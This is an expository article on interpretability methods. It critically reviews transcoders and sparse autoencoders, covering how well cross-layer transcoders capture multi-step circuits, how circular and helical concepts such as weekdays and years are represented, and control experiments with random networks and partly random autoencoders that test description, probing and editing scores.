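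Another reader suggested that a cross-layer transcoder with features in one layer could describe this task faithfully, and that the licence example shows only that one feature went missing in one case. Lange answered that no one-layer account can be faithful to a two-step circuit, however well it reconstructs the activations. He added that the sparsity objective makes omissions like the one in the licence example likely in general, and that the group was working on more cases. The toy model supports his point about incentives, but it is still unclear how often language models meet its conditions. A lookup table for 16 inputs is small, and the paper notes that such shortcuts may become infeasible with many more inputs.

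A third participant had already tried the remedy that the paper describes as most promising, on the language model Qwen 3. This remedy adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring the length of the joined vector, so nine vectors of length 1 count as 9 instead of 3. The number of active features per layer hardly changed. This could mean that the joined length is not the main reason for the early concentration. The tanh could also explain the result, because it caps the penalty on a feature under either way of measuring length.

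### What the layer-by-layer requirement guarantees

The main defence of transcoders is that they cannot differ much from the network, because they have to predict its true activations at every layer. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, but if two of them must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues rely on this requirement and on broad training data, but stress that neither guarantees the right mechanism.

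Matching activations constrains cross-layer transcoders less than the comparison suggests. In the Boolean network, the surrogate predicted the activations of both layers perfectly but misrepresented which activations produced which. Matching activations limits the values that a surrogate can pass on, but the surrogate can still compute a later value from earlier ones without using those in between.

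Even a per-layer transcoder has some of this freedom. The residual stream still carries a, b, c and d when it reaches the second layer, so a second-layer transcoder could ignore e, f, g and h and use the four one-step units instead, with exactly as many active features on every input as the correct solution. The per-layer transcoder in the paper found the correct solution, but neither fidelity nor sparsity required that solution. As with x₁ and x₂, the intermediate values are completely predictable from the original ones on the training inputs, so we cannot tell from the data which of them the network uses.

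Researchers therefore have to intervene on the network to learn which values it uses. Ameisen and colleagues treat their circuits as hypotheses for this reason. The circuits come from a version of the surrogate that is corrected on each prompt to match the network's output exactly, so that match is no evidence that a circuit is right. When they removed individual features, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the circuits predicted. Disturbances in the surrogate and in the network had effects in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Their checks of particular circuits were also fairly coarse, since they usually changed several features together and used whichever layer gave the largest effect.

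These results support claims about single steps better than claims about long chains. They are weakest as evidence that a step is absent, because a cross-layer transcoder can leave a step out without losing fidelity. The paper on unfaithful circuits proposes testing for a missing step by cutting the link between the layers that a cross-layer feature replaces. The behaviour should stay largely intact if those layers merely strengthen the same concept, but disappear if one layer computes something that the next one needs.

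## Sparse autoencoders and the agreement that concepts are separate directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) carry a different risk from transcoders, which is that readers take the way an SAE divides up the activations for the way the network organises its concepts. An SAE computes

z = g(W_enc·x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the vector of activations at one point in the network, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The features, their decoder vectors and the sparsity penalty work as they do in a transcoder.

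The function g differs between types of SAE. Some use ReLU. JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a learned threshold, while TopK keeps the k largest entries and needs no penalty.

Whatever the network does, the reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus a sum of a few directions with non-negative weights. The encoder also fixes the shape of the region in which each feature is on. A ReLU feature is on when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a constant, so its region is one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves that boundary. A TopK feature is on when its score is among the k largest. Doubling x, measured from a fixed centre, doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so whether a TopK feature is on depends only on the direction of x from that centre.

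*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) concludes that each type of SAE suits only concepts laid out in a particular way. ReLU and JumpReLU can give a concept its own feature only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. TopK needs concepts to lie at different angles and, because it always uses the same number of features, to have the same dimension.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for when ReLU features can pick out a concept. The conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. One feature can pick out a concept exactly if the concept's convex hull does not touch the convex hull of all the other points. Several features that must be on together need only a weaker condition, that the concept's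 convex hull contains none of the other points. These conditions describe what an SAE could represent, but training may still fail to find it.

### Clusters that no flat boundary isolates

Hindupur and colleagues tested the flat boundary on six round clusters of points in a plane. The clusters' centres were 60 degrees apart around the origin, at distances alternating between 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones.

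They scored each feature against each cluster with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of the feature's active points that belong to the cluster, and R is the share of the cluster's points on which the feature is active. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster and no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK features scored about the same on both, but not very high.

A feature has an F1 of 0.5 if it is active for the whole inner cluster and for two other clusters of the same size. A flat boundary can include the inner cluster and only one outer cluster, which gives an F1 of about 0.67, so the form of the encoder explains only part of the shortfall.

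An analyst can also still find the inner cluster by looking at pairs of features. If its centre is at (1, 0), one feature can be on where x₁ + 0.5·x₂ exceeds 0.6 and another where x₁ − 0.5·x₂ exceeds 0.6. Each region contains the inner cluster and one outer cluster, but only the inner cluster is in both. An analyst who names features one at a time would miss this concept.

In a second experiment, Hindupur and colleagues placed five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had the same total variance but 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of features for all five. It explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no single k suited both the 6-dimensional and the 126-dimensional cluster. The other SAEs used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

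### An encoder based on distance

To handle both problems, Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE. Each feature has a prototype, which is a point in the space of activations, and the encoder computes

z = sparsemax(−λ · squared distances from x to the prototypes)

Sparsemax maps a list of numbers to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, usually with many zeros. With prototypes at 0 and 1 on a line and λ = 1, an input x between them gives activations of 1 − x and x. Each feature is therefore active in a region around its prototype, and the number of active features can vary between inputs.

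SpaDE's best features reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. In the dimension experiment, with one choice of settings, the number of active features matched each cluster's dimension almost exactly.

Hindupur and colleagues then compared the autoencoders on activations from trained networks. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar and treated the parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best features had an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. The comparison gave ReLU and JumpReLU an advantage, because they were reported at their best result from a range of settings while SpaDE's settings were fixed. On activations from the image model DINOv2, with photographs from ten classes, SpaDE had the best-matching features in every class and reached an F1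 of 1 on four of them, including French horns and gas pumps.

F1 measures agreement with labels that people chose. The network may not treat gas pumps as one concept, so a low score in the image experiment could also mean that it groups the photographs differently.

SpaDE's form also builds in some agreement. Apart from any constant offset, its output is a weighted average of its decoder vectors, so it can never leave the region they enclose. It also separates concepts by distance, and Hindupur and colleagues tested only concepts that exclude each other. If an activation is the sum of a day and a colour, each prototype stands for one particular pair, so seven days and ten colours need 70 prototypes, while an ordinary SAE could use 17 directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves that such prototypes cannot lie close to the points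 of either concept alone. In the paper's tests on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62 percent of the variance, while ordinary SAEs explained at least 84 percent.

### A concept laid out on a circle

Suppose a network represents the time of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, in a plane within its activations, and all points on the circle are equally common. An SAE has m features for it, with evenly spaced directions, and can switch on only one at a time. If a point is at an angle φ from the nearest direction, its best approximation is cos φ times that direction, and the squared error is sin²φ. The angle φ is spread evenly between −π/m and π/m, and the variance of the points is 1. The unexplained share of variance is therefore the average of sin²φ:

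1/2 − sin(2π/m)/(4π/m)

The error is about 6 percent for m = 7 and 2 percent for m = 12. For large m it is close to π²/(3m²), so doubling the number of features cuts it to about a quarter.

TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with thresholds at cos(π/m) both reach these figures. ReLU does not, because a ReLU activation starts from zero at the edge of its region. If the regions do not overlap, a ReLU SAE leaves at least a sixth of the variance unexplained however large m is, so a good ReLU SAE needs overlapping features.

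Both SAEs are faithful by the usual standard, but one shows seven separate concepts and the other twelve. The number comes from the size of the dictionary, since the circle has no such divisions. Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so the consensus rule would discard every particular direction. It would keep the false claim that there are m concepts, with one present at a time.

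Two features with activations x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1 can reproduce the circle exactly if the decoder subtracts the added constants. But both features are active almost everywhere, so with a penalty of λ per active feature, this solution has a loss of 2λ, compared with λ + 0.064 for the seven-feature solution. Separate concepts give the lower loss whenever λ exceeds 0.064, or 0.022 with twelve features. However small the penalty, a large enough dictionary makes this true. This is agreement by selection, and a TopK SAE with k = 1 builds it in by allowing only one active feature.

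Increasing m, the number of directions, can expose the mistake. Suppose the activations sit only at the seven corners of a regular heptagon, one for each day. With six directions, two neighbouring days must share one, and 5.4 percent of the variance stays unexplained. With seven, the unexplained variance drops to zero. If the activations instead fill a continuous circle, going from six to seven directions only reduces it from 8.6 to 6.4 percent, and it keeps shrinking gradually as m grows. An abrupt drop to zero at seven is therefore a reason to believe that the activations form seven separate points.

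Having one feature on at a time is no reason to believe that the seven days have unrelated directions, because seven perpendicular directions would give the same pattern of activations as the heptagon. The two cases differ in the decoder, where the heptagon's directions all lie in one plane and neighbouring ones have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while perpendicular directions have a similarity of 0.

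### Features of more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when several dimensions form one feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They suggest latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds with one direction each as an example of parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate determines the other up to its sign, and no rotation makes one coordinate zero whenever the other is active.

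Real features rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measure degrees of reducibility. One measure is the largest share of a feature's values that a single projection sends close to zero. For days of the week arranged in a heptagon, that share is two in seven, because no line passes through more than two corners. If each day had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the share would be six in seven.

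The researchers used SAEs to search for irreducible features. Because of the sparsity penalty, they expected an SAE to learn many directions within the plane of a two-dimensional feature, as in the circle example. They grouped decoder directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the result. In three of the GPT-2 groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, respectively, lay around circles in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers found few other groups that they could interpret.

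The circles affect some models' answers. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered 8. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task, so finding a circle does not show that a model calculates with it.

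Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle of days might be continuous, because in Mistral 7B "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size away from the circle, along the direction separating late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

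The same pattern appeared in ordinary text. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, they formed seven clusters with few points between them. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the activation along one day's line towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other day.

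The result concerns the days of the week, a concept with only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Seven is probably the right number of SAE features for the days. But it would be a mistake to treat those features as unrelated directions, because Mistral and Llama depend on how the days are arranged in the plane when they count forward from a day.

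### Capturing a curve or tiling it

Bhalla and colleagues also study continuous concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activations for temperatures and ages follow lines, while those for years form a helix and those for colours form a curved, bowl-like surface. They distinguish two ways an SAE can represent such a set of activations.

An SAE captures the set if a small, fixed group of features reproduces all of it, and the group has no more features than the dimension of the flat space that contains the set, which is two for a circle. An SAE tiles the set if different features respond to different stretches of it. Tiling ranges from shattering, where the stretches barely overlap, to dilution, where many features overlap and no small group is enough. The seven-feature solution for the circle is an example of shattering.

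They also prove that a dictionary captures a set lying in k dimensions if k of its directions span exactly those dimensions and no two of its directions have a similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. The limit is 1/3 for a circle, and seven evenly spaced directions exceed it. The proof assumes an ideal method of choosing the active features, so an ordinary encoder may do worse.

To recognise tiling, Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each feature is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

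probability of s ∝ exp( sum of Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢ·sᵢ )

hᵢ accounts for how often each feature is on. Jᵢⱼ measures whether features i and j tend to be on together, given all the others. Under capture, the couplings within a group are mostly positive, because the same features are on together at every point. Shattering produces strongly negative couplings, and dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative ones.

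Negative couplings alone do not show that features tile a curve, since features for unrelated alternatives, such as seven dog breeds that never occur together, would also have them. The decoder directions also help distinguish the two cases, because features that tile a curve span far fewer dimensions than there are features.

Bhalla and colleagues tried the method on artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with k near 4, shattered them at lower values and diluted them at higher ones. The couplings could still group the right features when k was outside the best range.

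None of the five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, at several sparsity levels, captured the curves compactly. The explained variance kept rising as the number of features grew well beyond the dimension of each curve, which indicates dilution. For the years, most SAEs had some features that activated according to the last digit and others that followed the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these features could easily describe it correctly and still not notice the helix.

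Their comparison of grouping methods casts doubt on the one Engels and colleagues used. The comparison used the three features most relevant to each of colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often features are on together both grouped the nine features correctly, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. This may be because, in the heptagon, days two apart have a similarity of −0.22 and days three apart −0.90, so only neighbours look related. Nine features are a small test, though, and Engels and colleagues did find the days with their method.

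Different types of SAE learned different features, but they agreed closely on the geometry of each curve. That agreement adds little to the fidelity figures, because any SAE that reproduces points accurately also reproduces the distances between them, whatever features it uses. Many sets of features can tile the same curve equally well, which also helps explain why two training runs may learn different directions.

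### Steering and editing

Defenders of SAEs can point out that people use the features to change what a network does. If pushing an activation along a feature's direction changes the output as the feature's description predicts, the SAE's form cannot have produced that result, because the network computed the output.

Engels and colleagues took the plane of the weekday group from an SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B and changed the day by editing the activation within that plane. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a lower number means a more successful edit. The SAE's plane scored −2.01, against −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations on the task. When they applied both layer-8 planes to layer 6, the SAE's plane still scored −2.32, but the fitted plane had almost no effect (0.029). The SAE had apparently found something that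 more than one layer shares.

This supports the group of weekday features as a whole, but it does not show that each feature is a separate concept. Whether steering can show that depends on the kind of edit. In the heptagon, Monday's and Tuesday's directions are 51 degrees apart, and switching Monday's feature off and Tuesday's on gives exactly the representation of Tuesday. The same edit would succeed if the days had perpendicular directions, so its success is not evidence for either arrangement.

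Adding one day's direction without removing another's distinguishes days arranged in a circle from days with perpendicular directions. On the circle, if the activation is at Monday and an analyst adds Tuesday's direction at full strength, the result lies halfway between the two days in angle and 1.8 times as far from the centre as before. Its component along Monday's direction rises from 1 to 1.62. Adding Thursday's direction instead reduces that component to 0.10. With perpendicular directions, it would stay at 1 in both cases. An analyst can therefore move the activation along one feature's direction and measure the effect on the other features. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation to many positions inside and outside the circle, and the pattern of answers indicated that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

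Bhalla and colleagues use the same geometry to explain why steering with single features is often ineffective or brittle. If a feature covers one patch of a curve, pushing the activation far along that feature's direction moves it off the curve, to values that rarely or never occur in ordinary use. Hindupur and colleagues also cite studies in which prompting a model controlled it better than SAE edits did.

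Steering with a single feature makes most sense when the concept varies along one direction. Hindupur and colleagues give the truth of a statement as an example. Steering more strongly then produces more of the same concept, which an analyst can check by trying several strengths.

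## Sparse autoencoders trained on networks that learned nothing

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for anyone to inspect, so researchers rely on automatic scores. The most common score measures how well a language model's short description of a feature predicts when that feature is active. Consistently high scores across many SAEs suggest that networks learn concepts people can name, but the strength of this evidence depends on how high an SAE would score on a network that had learned nothing.

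A null network shows how often SAEs score well when the network has learned nothing. An analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, trains the same kind of SAE and computes the same score. Suppose 90% of SAEs score above 0.8 on trained networks. If only 5% do on random networks, a score above 0.8 makes the odds that training produced the features 18 times as high. If 85% do, it makes them only 1.06 times as high. The random network has the same architecture and still receives real text, so the comparison separates what training adds from what the text and architecture supply.

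### Scores on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers also published the models' starting weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model.

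| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original starting weights | Original starting values |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

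They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B describe each feature from passages that activated it. Llama was then given passages with some tokens marked and used only the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

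For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The share of variance explained was broadly similar for trained and random networks but often far lower for the noise control. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew.

The noise control scores near chance even though its weights are trained, while the random versions score well with untrained weights. In all the high-scoring versions, a given token always enters the network as the same list of numbers. The score therefore seems to depend more on the regularity of the text than on anything the network learned.

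The features of the random networks fit this reading. One feature from a step-0 network was most active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics shoes. Another, from layer 20 of a re-randomised network, was most active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama described this second feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so single-token features do not always get good descriptions.

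The residual stream of the largest Pythia model has 4,096 dimensions, and its SAEs have 262,144 features, about five times the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. The stream also carries each token's embedding through every layer, even when the weights are random. An SAE can therefore give every common token its own feature when the network has computed nothing of interest.

Heap and colleagues measured how closely a feature is tied to single tokens by computing the entropy of its activation across tokens. Entropy is 0 if the feature responds to one token and about 2.1, using natural logarithms, if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks, the average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

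Entropy alone does not measure abstraction. The noise control had the highest entropy, and its features responded to many tokens for no describable reason. Entropy is more informative alongside description accuracy. In the random versions of the largest model, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model also had features that responded to many tokens and had accurate descriptions.

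### Two explanations and some contrary findings

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks have structure that an SAE can pick up. One is that the text is already sparse, because any passage involves only a few of the many things a text could be about, and random layers preserve this. Suppose the input to a layer is x = D·s + noise, where s is a long list that is mostly zeros and each column of D is the direction for one entry. A layer that multiplies by any matrix W produces

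W·x = (W·D)·s + W·noise

Suppose a layer's input is x = Ds, where s is a sparse list of feature activations and the columns of D are the feature directions. A linear layer with random weights W then outputs Wx = (WD)s, which has the same sparse activations but new directions WD. An SAE can find these directions even though W is random. The derivation covers only linear layers, but in a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions, the sparse structure also survived a random network with ReLU units.

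The other explanation is that random layers add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. Before the network, SAEs reconstructed the structured data with far fewer active features than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the random network's output looks fairly sparse whatever the input.

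"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" does not settle which of the two explanations is right, and its comparison of five versions of Pythia cannot. That would require feeding noise embeddings to a network with random weights, but the paper's noise control uses trained weights.

Heap and colleagues also cite two contrary findings. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, which is consistent with the low scores of the smallest random Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained chess-playing transformers than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues explain that individual words are rare and already carry meaning, so a feature tied to one word looks like a concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not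 be rare and does not correspond to any single input.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found a difference between trained and random models, using a method that looks for features in a model's raw dimensions. The average score was between 0.60 and 0.68 on random versions of three language models and between 0.76 and 0.84 on the trained versions. An unsupervised search of the random models returned one feature in 600 attempts, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". Some methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones, so each method and score needs its own control.

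### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network trained and made part of the SAE random instead. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. They trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- In the frozen decoder version, every decoder vector keeps its random starting direction and only the encoder learns.
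- In the soft-frozen version, decoder vectors can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder vectors stay random and the SAE learns only its thresholds and decoder.

Besides variance explained and description scores, the evaluation included two common tests. Sparse probing picks the feature that best indicates a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how accurately that feature classifies texts. Causal editing swaps feature values between two tokens, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The causal editing score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else.

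The restricted SAEs came close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing and 0.79 against 0.85 on variance explained. But these figures come from more than one restricted version. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK, an SAE that limits the number of active features per batch of inputs instead of per input.

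| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Each restriction tests some scores better than others. Descriptions and probing depend only on the features' activations, which the encoder alone determines. A trained encoder with a random decoder can score well on both, but that would not show that the scores are meaningless. The relevant control is the frozen encoder, which did worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, and only about 30 percent of its features had description scores above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE's description scores averaged 0.90.

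Even so, 30 percent is a lot for features whose encoder directions are random, and a probing accuracy of 0.64 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features, a few will match any concept by chance. If, for illustration, random features had accuracies centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 73,728 would reach about 0.63. A gallery of the most interpretable features is weak evidence because an SAE with a random encoder can produce one too.

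Editing depends on the decoder directions, so the frozen decoder is the strict control for it. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to make the intended change but preserves everything else. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than doing nothing, and the editing score does distinguish it from the trained SAE. In the other two settings Korznikov and colleagues tested, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. Close scores there mean little, since no SAE did much better than an edit with no effect.

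The soft-frozen decoder is the only restricted version that matched the trained SAE on editing, but its directions are not really random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction d can be 0.8·d + 0.6·u, where u is any direction perpendicular to d. If u is the direction of a real concept, the vector has a similarity of 0.6 with that concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

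Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given concept, and conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions. But a vector can be useful at a similarity of 0.6. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. These results show that an SAE can pass the editing test with directions far from the network's concepts, but not that it can pass without learning anything about them.

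The word "match" also overstates the general result. In 30 comparisons with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. With so few runs, a non-significant gap is not evidence that the SAEs perform equally well. To measure the noise in such scores, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE for the same layer of Gemma five times. By his estimate, two single scores must differ by about 0.016 on descriptions and 0.035 on one-feature probing for the difference to be reliable. If the scores of Korznikov and colleagues are about as noisy, their gap of 0.03 on descriptions is small but real, while the equal gap on probing could be noise.

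### Four architectures that find the same common features

Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

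When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 percent, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents per input. In a more realistic version, some features were active on 6 percent of inputs and others on only 3 in a million. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Variance explained is therefore a poor measure of how much of the true dictionary an SAE has found.

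All four types found the most common features and missed the rare ones. The common features are real, so their agreement on those is correct. But someone comparing the four dictionaries might also conclude that a concept missing from all of them is missing from the network, which would be wrong here for more than half of the features.

All four types of SAE miss the rare features because of their training objective. They minimise average reconstruction error under a sparsity limit, and representing a feature reduces that error roughly in proportion to how often the feature is active. In the long-tailed data, the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activations, and the rarest half account for 0.7 percent. An SAE can therefore ignore the rarest half with almost no increase in error.

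This is agreement by selection, since each of these SAEs has enough decoder vectors to hold the true dictionary. Adding a fifth architecture with the same objective would not help much. An analyst who suspects that a concept is missing could retrain on data where the concept is common, although repeating one input too often can create a feature the network lacks, as in Olah's toy transcoder.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but this is not obvious, because their artificial activations combine many features in few dimensions. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, about 40 inactive features will by chance line up with the activation as strongly as a typical active one. If Gemma's activations were sums of 160 random directions out of 73,728, only about five inactive features would, because the activations have 2,304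 dimensions. This comparison is rough because real features are not random directions. On a benchmark with more structured correlations, however, the ranking was the same. TopK recovered features best, and the other three did poorly despite explaining 77 to 89 percent of the variance.

### What a failed control discredits

A score that is as high on a random network as on a trained one cannot be evidence that training produced the features, but the trained network's features may still be real. Suppose SAEs on both networks score 0.85 on average, and every feature of the random network stands for one token, while 40 percent of the trained network's features stand for abstract concepts. The averages are the same because a description of a single token is as easy to check as a description of a concept. Heap and colleagues state that their result does not mean SAEs fail to find meaningful features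 in trained networks, and Korznikov and colleagues call theirs a critique of evaluation, not a judgment on SAEs.

The SAE's single-token features are also accurate, because a random network does represent which token it has just read. It would be a mistake, though, to present the same kind of feature in a trained network as something the network learned.

A correct surrogate should also do well on a useful score. Chanin tested this on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. He compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect SAE, which had the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 features. The score was spurious correlation removal, which measures how well deleting features removes a deliberate bias from a classifier. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones. On Gemma, one version of the same score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE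 is better. A poor result on such a test is therefore weak evidence about an SAE's quality.

Sparse probing did better, and its scores generally rose with how well an SAE matched the true directions. But when the classifier could use 16 features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single known features, even though their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So a score can fail to separate good surrogates from mediocre ones because the task is too easy.

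Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how consistently SAE features recur across training runs. They trained many SAEs from different random starting points, both on GPT-2 and on a GPT-2 with random weights. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it. Descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly, as in the Pythia experiments. But a large share of the trained network's features were stable, while the stable share collapsed on the random network, and this contrast held over a wide range of similarity thresholds.

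## Agreement between repeated runs that comes from the training recipe

Recurrence across training runs separated a trained GPT-2 from a random one, and researchers often use it to decide which SAE features to trust. A number called the seed determines the random choices in SAE training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same feature, the seeds probably did not produce it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only 30 percent of features recurred between runs on Llama 3 8B.

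Repeated runs on the same network usually also share a penalty and a dictionary size, and sometimes a starting point. Any of these can make the runs agree.

### Measuring recurrence

Two features usually count as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the same threshold used in the comparison with the random GPT-2. Some researchers let several features share the same nearest match, while others pair features one to one to maximize total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and got nearly the same set of matches.

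The threshold similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees. Chance almost never produces it, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But features that divide a concept arbitrarily can still pass the threshold. In the earlier example of a concept on a circle, suppose two runs each rotate the seven directions by a random angle. Every direction in one run is then within 26 degrees of a direction in the other, a similarity of at least 0.90, so all seven features count as recurring.

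### Archetypal autoencoders

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more reproducible by restricting where their directions can lie. They grouped a vision model's activations into clusters and built the decoder from the cluster centres:

D = W·C + Λ

Each row of C is a cluster centre that stays fixed during training. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that sum to 1, so each row of W·C is a weighted average of the centres. Λ is a correction of limited size. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere.

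For SAEs with 2,000 features trained on the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched directions in different runs was 0.93 for archetypal SAEs and 0.54 for TopK SAEs. Both explained about 89 percent of the variance. Fel and colleagues argued that archetypal SAEs agree more because their directions are tied to the data and so cannot drift as far between runs.

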